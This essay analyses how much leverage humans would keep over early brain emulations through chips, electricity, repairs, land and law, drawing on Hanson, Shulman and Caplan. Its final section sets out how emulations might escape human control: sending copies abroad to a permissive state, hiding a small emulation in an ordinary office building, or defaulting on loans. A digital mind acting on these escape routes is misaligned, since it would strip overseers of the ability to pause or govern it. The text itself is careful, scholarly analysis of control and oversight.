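# Human leverage over early brain emulations: hardware, energy and territory

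## What would humans still control when the first emulations appear?

A brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. The economist Robin Hanson calls it an "em", though in the 1990s he wrote "upload". Nobody has built one. If somebody does, the first emulations will run on computers that humans (people living in biological bodies) own, in buildings they maintain, on power they sell and under laws they passed. The reasons to doubt that this apparently strong position would last lie mostly in what an emulation is and in an argument about wages that Hanson published in 1994.

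### Copying, speed and storage

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by running the same internal causal processes at a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

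Hanson argues in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that builders could emulate a brain without understanding how it thinks. They would need a good enough model of each small unit (a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells), the state of every unit and the connections between them. He compares this to moving a program to a new machine without knowing how the program works.

Of the three properties of software that affect ems' bargaining position, the most important is that ems can be copied. Anyone who loads an em's state into blank hardware gets a second worker with the same memories and skills, and the two diverge only from then on. Raising and training a human worker takes about two decades, but an em population can grow as fast as factories make hardware and someone pays for it.

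Ems can also run at different speeds. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to about a million times faster. His typical working em runs a thousand times faster than a human, so it would experience ten days of negotiation as about 27 years if it stayed at that speed throughout.

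Finally, an em can stop and start again. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save an archive copy every five subjective minutes, so an em that lost its machine would lose only its latest memories. In a dispute, a stored em can wait out a shortage that would kill a human, but whoever controls the hardware can also stop the em and choose when to restart it.

### Why wages would fall

Hanson's 1994 argument starts with one upload, a contract lawyer who has no particular wish for more people like herself. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she will plausibly agree as long as she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on what it can earn. If lawyers' wages are high enough, a copy with no savings can borrow the price of its brain and body and still find life worthwhile while paying off the debt.

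Hanson gives the reasoning in words, but it fits in one line. Let *w* be the yearly wage the copy can expect, *m* the lowest yearly income at which the lawyer would think its life worth having, *K* the price of the hardware, and *r* the yearly loan payment as a fraction of that price. She agrees to the copy whenever

*w* ≥ *m* + *rK*.

Suppose lawyers earn $100,000 a year, an uploaded lawyer would settle for $10,000, and the loan for each copy of her costs $15,000 a year. Making another copy is worthwhile as long as the wage *w* is above $25,000. Each copy adds a lawyer looking for clients, which lowers *w*, so copying continues until *w* reaches $25,000. If another upload of equal skill would settle for $5,000, that upload's copies take the work and the wage falls to $20,000. Most uploads might refuse to live like this without changing the result. A few willing ones are enough, provided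 there are too many of them to agree among themselves to keep wages up.

The same mechanism applies to trades in which no upload has any training, since a lender can finance a copy while it learns. It also affects *m* itself. The people who multiply are those who value life even when it is hard, and investors have good reason to seek them out, so the typical upload comes to want less. Hanson expected wages to fall toward the bare cost of running a mind. By 2016 he had estimated that once about a thousand scanned people compete for jobs and a thousand useful tweaks to their minds are available, nearly all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities.

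A human lawyer could not live on such low wages, but Hanson argues that humans would not need to, because total wealth would rise while wages fell. Much of what the copies earn would go to pay for loans and hardware, so a human who owned shares in the lenders could stop working and still grow richer. This holds only for humans who already own assets, and only while the borrowers pay. These humans would be creditors rather than workers, and would depend on the law to make borrowers pay.

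*The Age of Em* describes the resulting economy, in which factories can make workers as well as machines. Today they can make only machines, which add less and less output when there is nobody free to run them. Hanson estimates that output in an em economy would double every few weeks. He bases this partly on how long factories now take to produce their own mass in goods, and partly on how growth sped up between the foraging, farming and industrial eras, though three eras are few to extrapolate from. Humans live at the margins of this economy, much like retirees, and their wealth grows quickly but shrinks as a share of the total.

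A hypothetical case shows that those two claims are compatible. If the economy doubles every month and human wealth doubles every two months, then after a year humans are 64 times richer and the economy is 4,096 times bigger. If humans owned everything at the start, their share would have fallen from 100 percent to under 2 percent. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said that the whole em era might last only a year or two. On that timetable, human bargaining power would last only months.

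The sociologist James Hughes attacked the scenario in an email exchange later published as Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. He said that most people have little confidence that they would share in such a boom, and he wanted income guarantees, limits on copying and labor law for uploads. Hanson replied that he was forecasting, not recommending, and that economists begin with a lightly regulated model because it is the simplest. He also argued that any policy that raised upload wages far above the cost of an upload would prevent most uploads from existing. Hughes agreed and was content with that result, saying that people who do not yet exist have no right to be created.

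So they disagreed less about the economics than about whether governments could and should limit copying. That matters because Hanson's baseline deliberately leaves out much of what humans could bargain with. It also describes a world some way past the transition. He noted in 1994 that, at the start, uploads would lack good bodies, most of their co-workers would be human, and most physical processes would run at human pace. He thought janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'.

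### How far off emulation is

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Emulating a brain requires recording what neurons do in a living brain, mapping how they connect, and building a model that fits both. None of these steps is close to complete for a human brain.

The largest complete wiring map, by number of neurons, is of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that it has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. The best human map that Zanichelli and colleagues report covers a cubic millimeter of cortex, 0.00007 percent of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Recording neural activity is further behind, and no one has yet captured 90 percent of an animal's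 neurons at once, even in a worm with only about 300.

Simulations have reached larger numbers of neurons by guessing at details that have not been mapped. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a 2024 run at Fudan University in China that modelled all 86 billion human neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. It covered five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of natural speed, and the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, describes a more detailed model of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku.

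Even the virtual fly is unfinished, and Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls it "very much a work-in-progress". When hobbyists used the new fly map to make videos of virtual flies playing computer games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". He explained that a wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell, and that in many of the demonstrations separately trained software produced most of the behaviour.

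Schons optimistically dates the first human emulation to the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years, and puts its cost at tens of billions of dollars. He expects it to be generic, pieced together from many people's data, so it would not be an emulation in the sense used here. It would not fit Hanson's argument very well either, because there the lawyer is worth copying for the contract law she already knows.

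### If AI comes first

Hanson's 1994 paper assumed that emulations would arrive before human-level artificial intelligence. In 2016 he still expected AI software to be less than halfway to human ability when the first emulations appeared, which would leave a long period of demand for their labor. AI progress up to December 2026 has put that order in doubt. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, with emulation later.

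Such AI would not produce emulations immediately either, because someone would still have to preserve, slice, stain and image the tissue, and test the whole method on mice before destroying a human brain with it. The essay estimates that this would take six months if everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year. Schons similarly argues that chemistry and hands-on skill limit any speed-up.

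Human bargaining power depends a good deal on whether emulations or human-level AI comes first. If emulations come first, only humans will be able to climb a pylon or rebuild a pump, so that labor will be worth something. If human-level AI comes first, robots under its direction may already do such work by the time the first em is running. Cheap AI would also undercut the ems. With no demand for em lawyers, for example, nobody would lend money to copy one, and the population explosion Hanson describes may never start. Hanson's order, with emulations first, is therefore the favorable case for human labor. Who owns the machines and land depends much less on which technology comes first.

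### Leverage, and its two sources

Leverage is the ability to get better terms by credibly threatening to withhold something the other side needs. How much leverage humans have depends on the answers to three questions.

Owning something that emulations need gives leverage only if the owner can withhold it. If fifty companies rent out computers and one turns emulations away, they can go to the other forty-nine. A government that can give orders to all fifty could deny them access altogether. Humans do not bargain as a single group, so much of what they collectively own gives no particular person or institution any power.

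How much a loss hurts the other side depends on its outside option, meaning what it can get without an agreement. Ems are an unusual case because they can be stored. An em that is paused during a blackout loses only calendar time, but that delay may do serious harm if the em has a loan to service and rivals elsewhere are still running.

In Hanson's economy, humans who withheld hardware, energy or land from ems would also hurt themselves, because they live on rents, dividends and loan payments that ultimately come from the work of ems. Shutting down the data centers would cut off that income, including pensions. A threat to shut down the em economy therefore becomes less believable as humans grow richer from it.

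Humans could withhold either their labor or the use of their assets from early emulations. Labor dependence is emulations' need for human hands and know-how to keep their hardware and power running and growing. Asset control is humans' ownership of, and legal authority over, the machines, power plants and land that emulations use, whoever does the work. Humans can have one form of leverage without the other. They would have only asset control over a power station that robots run and a human pension fund owns, and only labor leverage over a data center that emulations have bought but that still needs human electricians.

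Emulations depend on human labor until machines can do the work. They have a head start, since an emulated electrician already knows the trade and lacks only a body to practise it with. Replacing human labor does not transfer ownership of any assets, however. Humans lose control of those only when emulations can buy out, outvote or defy the owners and states that hold them.

An ordinary em could buy assets only slowly, because its wage would barely cover its hardware. But Hanson expects selection to favor lines of copies that earn the highest long-run return, and these could legally buy humans out over time. Their control would depend more on which assets they bought than on how much they spent, since two percent of the world's wealth might control a lot if it were invested in the land under the data centers but would control very little if it were spread across scattered shares.

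Humans could lose control of elections faster. In a state that gave every copy a vote, anyone able to pay for enough copies could create a majority. Hanson wrote in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might need substantial change, and he argues in his later book that one vote per emulation works badly. Humans will decide whether the first emulations get votes at all, and this may be one of the most important decisions humans control.

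The remaining risk is that ems stop paying their loans and take the capital. In 1994 Hanson replied to this worry by asking why our children do not do the same, or why short people do not rise up tonight and kill the tall. He argued that groups that live and trade together rarely revolt, partly because each faction fears being next, so the safest course is to integrate uploads fully and not treat them as property. He later used the same logic in comparing humans to retirees, whom we seldom kill or rob. The comparison is somewhat stronger because his ems also grow old and retire, which gives working ems a reason to want retirees' savings protected. But a rule that protected only retired ems would be enough for that purpose. The argument extends to humans only if both groups hold their property under the same law and through the same institutions, so that robbing one would put the other at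 risk.

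## What would early emulations need from human industry, and how soon would its loss hurt?

The answer depends first on how much hardware one emulation needs, and published estimates differ by a factor of a million billion. In 1994 Hanson assumed that a brain model running at human speed needs 10¹⁵ instructions a second and 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and quote a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second from the field's 2008 roadmap. The range is wide because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation has to copy. If each neuron can be modelled as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires, about 10¹⁸ operations a second is enough. Modelling the electrical state of every stretch of every neuron's branches takes about 10²², and tracking proteins takes even more.

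### Chips, power and the electricity bill

Zanichelli and colleagues also modeled a middle case in which each neuron has five electrically separate parts and each synapse (the junction between two neurons) briefly strengthens or weakens with use. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts this case at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98 percent of them spent on synapses, and argues that most of that work is unnecessary. The model updates all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, although a typical cortical neuron fires only one to five times a second. Recalculating a synapse only when a signal reached it would cut the total computation by a factor of 10 to 50. Even after adding the long-term learning that the 2025 case leaves out, the essay estimates 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second.

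At that point memory becomes the limit. The chips have to hold the state of every synapse, active or idle, which takes between one and 3.5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Nvidia's H100, the processor analysts use as a yardstick for AI hardware, holds 80 gigabytes, so the essay estimates that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with 20,000 as the central figure. These numbers are rough. The author worked them out with the help of an AI model, and the central figure assumes that an emulation can do without its weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in a simulation of this kind. But Zanichelli and colleagues also conclude that memory and the links between chips limit large brain simulations more than processing power does.

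Power use follows from the number of chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that chips equal to 15 million H100s draw over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. According to the *AI Chip Sales* database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, a whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. A fair round figure is therefore about 1.5 kilowatts per H100, which costs about $1,050 a year at $80 per megawatt-hour.

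*Largest AI Data Center* counts chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s worldwide at the end of March 2026. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At those rates the total in early December 2026 would be between 38 and 45 million. The table uses 40 million and assumes that an H100 performs 67 trillion operations a second on brain simulation. The chip's much higher advertised speed comes from circuits that only help with the dense arithmetic of AI models.

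| Model of the brain | Operations per second | H100s per emulation | Power | Electricity per year | Emulations on 40 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 estimate, processing only | 10¹⁵ | 15 | 22.5 kW | $16,000 | 2.7 million |
| 1994 estimate, including its memory | 10¹⁵ | 1,600 | 2.4 MW | $1.7 million | 25,000 |
| Simple firing neurons, processing only | 10¹⁸ | 15,000 | 22.5 MW | $16 million | 2,700 |
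| Five-part neurons, synapses updated on demand | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 20,000 | 30 MW | $21 million | 2,000 |
| Five-part neurons, constant updates, processing only | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 210,000 | 315 MW | $220 million | 190 |
| Detailed electrical model, processing only | 10²² | 150 million | 225 GW | $160 billion | None at full speed |

In the second row, memory determines how many chips are needed. On Hanson's figures, 15 modern chips could do the arithmetic, but holding the data would take about 1,600.

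Practice is well behind these estimates. At the speeds that Zanichelli and colleagues report, the Fudan simulation would have needed over 900,000 processors, instead of 14,000, to run as fast as a living brain. Those processors were older chips with 16 gigabytes of memory each, and the software was at an early stage, but nobody has yet achieved the engineering needed for the lower rows of chip counts in the table.

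### When starving an emulation would start to matter

Renting 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares this with a senior professional at $200 an hour. It estimates that an emulation could run at up to five times human speed, so its work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as a human's. The same chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

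Emulations at that price would take nobody's job. They would exist because a laboratory wanted to study them or a rich person hoped to outlive their body. They would be very easy to shut down. In the essay's model, all of an emulation's chips must finish each step together, every tenth of a millisecond. Light in optical fiber travels only 20 kilometers in that time, so the hardware must be on one campus, probably behind one grid connection. Humans would have almost total power over such an emulation, but they would gain very little by using that power because the emulation would have little to offer in return.

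The limit on speed also removes one of the advantages that Hanson gives his ems, which is running at a thousand times human speed. Early emulations on this hardware could not reach even ten times human speed, because the processors could not finish one step before the next was due, so they would negotiate at close to human pace.

To compete with the $200-an-hour professional at human speed, an emulation would have to run on 100 chips instead of 20,000. The 40 million chips of late 2026 could then run 400,000 emulations, each drawing 150 kilowatts and using about $105,000 of electricity a year. If better software made this possible, all 400,000 could start running as fast as owners chose to reassign their existing chips. Better hardware would take longer. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the memory of leading supercomputers grew about 540-fold between Japan's Earth Simulator, in 2004, and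 America's El Capitan, some 20 years later. A 200-fold gain at that rate would take about 17 years, although memory per machine is only a rough guide to memory per dollar.

Four hundred thousand professionals would make a noticeable difference in a few trades but very little in the world economy. To do the work of 100 million people at 100 chips each, emulations would need 10 billion chips, 250 times the 2026 stock. With capacity growing 2.6-fold a year, reaching that number would take almost six years. So emulations would need new hardware most urgently just after they became worth hiring, when its suppliers would have more leverage than at any earlier time.

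### From minutes to years

The inputs below are listed by how soon their loss would affect emulations. The times are approximate. Those for cooling, backup power and repairs are based on general engineering practice, because nobody has run an emulation and measured them.

| Input | When its loss bites | Who could withhold it | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the machines | At once | Data-center owners | Running emulations |
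| Cooling | Minutes | Site operators, local utilities | Running emulations |
| Electricity | Minutes to days | Utilities, grid operators, fuel suppliers | Running emulations |
| Spare parts and repairs | Hours to months | Technicians, server makers | Running emulations, a few at a time |
| New chips and memory | About three months | Nvidia and other designers, TSMC, three memory makers | Growth at first |
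| Transformers and turbines | Months to years | A few manufacturers | Growth, and recovery from breakdowns |
| Lithography machines | Years | ASML | Growth in chip production |

Backup generators would not help an emulation if the company renting it chips closed its account. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. If they owned the same share of the 40 million chips of late 2026 and all five turned emulations away, the other owners would still have 11.6 million chips, enough for 580 emulations at 20,000 chips each or 116,000 at 100 chips each. The five companies could nearly eliminate early emulations that need 20,000 chips by agreeing among themselves, but if emulations needed only 100, they would need governments to make the remaining owners refuse them too.

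Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. If the cooling pumps or fans stop, the chips shut themselves down within minutes to avoid damage. Cooling therefore needs backup power as much as the computers do. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to the computers' power use.

When the grid fails, batteries typically power a data center for the few minutes it takes to start the generators. After that, the data center can run only as long as it has fuel. A diesel generator produces roughly 3.7 kilowatt-hours per liter, so a 30-megawatt emulation would need about 8,000 liters an hour, or about six tanker loads a day. A site that stores two days' fuel would need human drivers to deliver more by the third day.

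A site that generated all its own power would not need the grid, but a gas-fired plant would still depend on whoever ran the pipeline. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes many such projects, most of them in the United States, where developers are tired of waiting for grid connections. Satellite tracking shows that many are still at an early stage. AI data centers are difficult to supply because their power demand swings quickly and widely. Emulations would probably be easier, because a waking brain is never idle for long.

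No single supplier could control the supply of electricity. Data centers of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to IEA figures in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*, and Ritchie estimates in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that AI used around 0.5 percent of the world's electricity. A utility has great power over a site it supplies but very little over emulations that can move to another site. The serious threat is disconnection, because raising the price would do little. Electricity is about 6 percent of the cost of renting a chip, so a fivefold increase in its price would raise the total by only about a quarter.

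Repairs matter more for an emulation than for most software, because thousands of chips have to work in step. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figure is disputed. If one chip in ten failed each year, an emulation running on 20,000 chips would lose one about every four and a half hours. It would stop each time until the system loaded its last saved state onto a spare. A site with 400 spares and no technicians would run out in 73 days. At that rate, an emulation running on only 100 chips would have a failure about every five weeks.

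If spares ran out, the operator could pause one emulation and use its chips to keep the others going, so the number running would fall gradually. At the same failure rate and with no new chips, it would fall by a tenth each year and halve in six and a half years. If one chip in five failed each year, it would halve in three years. These figures assume that everything else in the building keeps working. A failed pump or network switch can stop many emulations at once, and somebody has to be there to replace it.

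### Inputs that limit growth

Chips already sold but not yet running would at first hide the effects of a halt in production. Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 and that 16 million of them were running, assuming a chip takes about three months to go into service.

After that the cost of a halt depends on how fast emulations would otherwise have grown. If their hardware doubles every *D* months and a halt lasts *d* months, then at the end of the halt they have a fraction

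2^(−*d*/*D*)

of what they would have had. AI capacity growing 2.6-fold a year doubles about every nine months, so a one-year halt would leave it at 38 percent of its expected size. In an economy that doubled every month, as in the hypothetical case above, a three-month halt would leave one-eighth. Fast growth makes emulations more vulnerable to the slow-acting inputs.

Chip production is also far more concentrated than electricity production. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the advanced processors for most of them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Because memory determines the size of an emulation's hardware, these three companies would have even more leverage over emulations than they have over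 AI companies. Huawei offers an alternative within China, but its capacity is small so far. Its data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026).

The chip factories depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on chips. If ASML stopped selling new machines, the factories could keep using the ones they had, so output would stop growing long before it fell. Withholding service and spare parts would reduce output sooner.

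The factories also depend on what their staff know. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra calls TSMC the bottleneck in making AI chips. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know how to handle one particular machine or fault. Cotra answers that AI systems could train on that knowledge while the workers are still there, or learn by trial and error.

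Emulations differ from AI on this point because an emulated engineer would bring the knowledge along. But the engineer would first have to be scanned, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning one brain in a year would occupy about 16,000 microscopes, with components costing roughly one to two billion dollars. The same microscopes could then scan one more brain each year. A scanned specialist could be copied easily, but the copies would all know the same things. If Lee is right that the knowledge is spread over thousands of people, scanning specialists would not be enough by itself for emulations to take over the factories soon.

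Power equipment is another slow input. Tomales Bay Capital's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026) puts the wait for a transformer at more than 160 weeks. It is an investor's memo and weak evidence for the exact figure, but the general shortage is well documented. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports the IEA's finding that power production and distribution are barely keeping up with AI data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. If the memo is right, a developer who orders transformers on the day construction starts will have to wait at least a year after the building is finished to connect it to power.

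GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries get most orders for large gas turbines. More companies make transformers, so buyers have more alternatives, though every maker's order book may be full. Installed equipment usually lasts for decades. Emulations that had stopped expanding could do without the transformer makers until a transformer failed, but a site without a spare might then lose power for three years.

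The inputs whose loss would hurt soonest therefore mostly have many suppliers, and losing the most concentrated ones would take months or years to hurt. A single utility can cut power to one site immediately, while ASML could slow the whole industry, but not within a year. The main exception is access to existing machines, where a cutoff would hurt immediately and control is fairly concentrated, with five owners holding 71 percent.

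### What a shutdown does to a stored mind

An emulation can survive a loss of power. If each chip can write one gigabyte a second to permanent storage, it can save its 80 gigabytes in 80 seconds, and a backup battery can run for much longer than that. Even if the power failed without warning, the emulation would lose only what had happened since its last archive copy.

Keeping the saved copy is cheap. Storing two petabytes, the central estimate, would cost about $480,000 a year at the cloud-storage price of $20 per terabyte a month in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, compared with $350 million to keep the emulation running. Buying the storage outright would cost $20,000 to $100,000 once, based on the essay's figures. A disconnected drive uses no electricity, but drives and tapes decay, so somebody has to check them every few years and copy the contents to new ones.

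Storage also lets emulations share a power shortage. If a site loses half its power, all its emulations can survive by taking turns, each running for a day and then spending a day in storage. A human population that lost half its food could not share the loss that way.

How much the lost time hurts an emulation depends on what it owes. Suppose an emulation rents 100 chips for a total of $200 an hour and earns $210 an hour. If its landlord keeps charging through a 30-day blackout, it will wake up $144,000 in debt and need 600 days of continuous work to pay that off from its $10 hourly margin. An emulation that owned its hardware outright would resume work a month late, with no debt. Since competition drives most emulations toward renting on thin margins, the typical worker would be desperate to avoid even a short interruption, or would default and leave its creditor with the loss.

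How reassuring storage is also depends on who holds the copy, since a pause with no promised end is hard to tell apart from death. Hanson warned in 1994 of a worse possibility: an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies working as slaves. Emulations that feared this might refuse to leave their archives with the people they were bargaining with, and some might prefer deletion, so a shutdown would still threaten their lives.

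### What a cut-off costs humans

At first humans could easily do without emulations. The nearest present-day comparison is AI hardware. Epoch AI reports that investment in data centers, computers and networking made up 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent. This spending is a poor measure of how much work would stop without the machines. A small sector can also be vital, as electricity is, so emulations that ran hospitals and power grids could be hard to switch off even while they produced only a few percent of output.

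A simple calculation shows how the cost rises. Let *s* be the share of human income that depends on emulations' work and *T* the length of a cut-off in years, so that it costs humans *sT* of a year's income. Suppose it has a probability *p* of winning terms worth an extra fraction *g* of human income every year for *N* years. Leaving aside discounting, the cut-off is worth it only if

*pgN* > *sT*.

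If humans have even odds of winning an extra 2 percent of income for ten years by holding out, their expected gain is a tenth of a year's income. If 5 percent of their income depends on emulations, their losses would equal that gain after two years. If 80 percent does, they would equal it after about six and a half weeks. The real limit would probably be shorter. In the early years a human lawyer could take over from an emulated one, but after a decade of retirement few human lawyers might still know the work.

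Switching off all 40 million chips would also cost their owners $1.9 billion a day if each chip rented for $2 an hour. Most of what Hanson's low-paid ems earn goes to landlords, lenders and power companies. As long as humans own those businesses, they would bear nearly all the financial loss from a shutdown, while emulations would mostly lose time. The companies able to switch off the chips would lose the most by doing so. Some humans might gain, such as lawyers whom emulations had put out of work, but they would have to act through governments because they own none of the machines.

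Cutting off only some emulations would do humans much less harm than cutting off all of them. If a data center's owner refuses to run one family of copies, a rival family can take over that family's contracts, and humans hardly notice. Human owners could therefore keep a great deal of power over any particular emulation long after humans as a group had lost the ability to shut them all down. The exception would be a family of copies with skills that nobody else had.

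Withholding new chips also costs humans less than withholding power, because emulations already at work keep paying rent. But humans would give up growth, which is a large loss in a boom. If human wealth were doubling every two months, humans would end a three-month halt with just over a third of the wealth they would otherwise have had.

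## Could emulations escape human territory and law by finding a willing host?

An emulation could leave a country much more easily than a person or a factory, because only its data has to cross the border. The central estimate for one emulation is two petabytes, which would fit on about 70 large hard drives or could be sent over a 100-gigabit-per-second link in under two days. At its destination, however, the emulation would need another 20,000 chips in a building with power, and a government willing to let it run. It can escape one human state only by moving to another, or to a ship or satellite that some state still regulates.

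### What a state controls besides supply

A government that owned no chips and sold no electricity would still decide where data centers may be located, who may own property and which buildings the police may enter by force. Moving abroad weakens some of these powers more than others. The move also takes time if the new host has no spare data center, since Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) puts typical building times at 12 to 18 months.

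| Power | What the state can do to emulations inside it | What changes if they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Siting permits | Refuse new data centers or expansions | They can build elsewhere, a year or more later |
| Property and contract law | Void their contracts, seize what they own | Anything left behind stays exposed |
| Legal personhood | Treat them as someone's property | A host can recognize them, but other states need not |
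| Taxation | Tax their work or their hardware | The tax on work ends, while hardware that stays still pays |
| Police and armed force | Enter the building, seize machines and stored copies | Police powers end at the border, but missiles can cross it |

Some American states have already passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho barred it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from the legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah prohibited government bodies from granting or recognizing AI personhood in 2024. An Ohio bill of 2025 would also have stopped AI systems from marrying or owning property. The legislators had in mind software that was not copied from a human being, so a court would have to decide whether an emulation of a dead Idahoan counts as artificial intelligence, as the Idahoan, or as neither.

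If a host country let emulations own companies, they could also do business in countries that deny them personhood. Most countries let foreign companies buy land, sign contracts and sue, so an emulation could do all of that through its company unless lawmakers there also required checks on who controlled it.

Unlike a human refugee, an emulation that escapes by sending a copy abroad leaves its original behind, where the police can seize it along with any archives. The state then holds a hostage whom the escaped copy probably cares about and who knows most of its passwords and plans. Erasing every other copy before leaving would prevent this, but the emulation would then die if the transmission failed.

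Instead of moving to a willing host, an emulation could try to hide in its home country. Hanson thought in 1994 that covert uploading and copying might go on even under a world government, perhaps with the help of cryptography. Hiding looks impossible for an emulation that draws 30 megawatts on a single campus. But one that needed only 100 chips would draw 150 kilowatts, about as much as 120 American homes, and could run in an ordinary office building.

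Armed force is the only power in the table that a country can use beyond its own border, and the country using it may have no quarrel with the data center's owner or tenants. NYU Stern's *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on March 7, 2026, during Iran's war with the United States. A host that attracts many emulations would also give its enemies a valuable target.

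### One permissive state

Hanson expected voters to want bans. He wrote that if they get upset about foreign workers, they will hardly welcome wage competition from "machine-people" with strange values. But he argued that without a world government or strong agreements among many states, a ban in one country would only delay uploads until somebody developed them in another. He also thought the delay would do harm. Computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first uploads would run faster and cost less to copy, and the few people scanned first would have a bigger head start over everyone else.

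Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gave a military reason to doubt that bans would hold. If emulation economies double every few weeks, a nation that permits what others forbid could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other nations might drop their rules to prevent this. If they did not, the permissive nation could impose its values on them, by force if necessary.

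Shulman gives no formula, but a simple one shows how much the argument depends on the doubling time. Let *s* be the permissive state's share of world output at the start and *D* its doubling time, and suppose that output everywhere else stands still. The state's output equals that of the rest of the world combined after

*D* × log₂((1 − *s*)/*s*).

A country with 1 percent of world output would have to double its output about 6.6 times to match the current world total. That takes less than seven months if output doubles every month, and about five years if it doubles every nine months, which is the slower of the two recent growth rates for AI computing capacity.

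Seven months is a short time for lawmaking. The Texas legislature, for example, meets in regular session for under five months every two years. Five years would give other governments time to repeal their bans or agree on an embargo. The whole argument depends on the permissive state's doubling time, and an embargo would lengthen it because the state would still be buying its chips from a handful of foreign suppliers.

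Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason University, does not believe the em economy would double as fast as Hanson predicts. In a June 2016 review of *The Age of Em* for Econlib, an economics website, he wrote that "something as simple as zoning could do the trick" of slowing growth. He expected Hanson to answer that the em economy would start wherever the rules were friendliest, but argued that even those places have plenty of rules, especially for technologies that threaten whoever is in power. Caplan said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's yearly growth rate.

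Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, that people could have made the same argument before farming or industry, and that similar obstacles probably did delay both. He granted that regulation would delay the em economy too, but asked whether the obstacles would last once removing them "might quickly allow a city or nation to dominate the world". Only a government that believed this and moved first could gain that dominance. Hanson's answer partly concedes the point. Caplan is right about the period before any government has seen how fast an em economy can grow, which is also when humans have the most to bargain with.

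### What local bans have stopped

Caplan's zoning argument got a rough test in the United States in 2026, when residents objected to AI data centers because of their noise and their use of power and water. Emulations would draw the same complaints and also compete for office jobs, so opposition to them would probably be stronger.

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data center construction. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters chose tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by November 4. Boise, Idaho, then banned new "mega data centers", although nobody had applied to build one.

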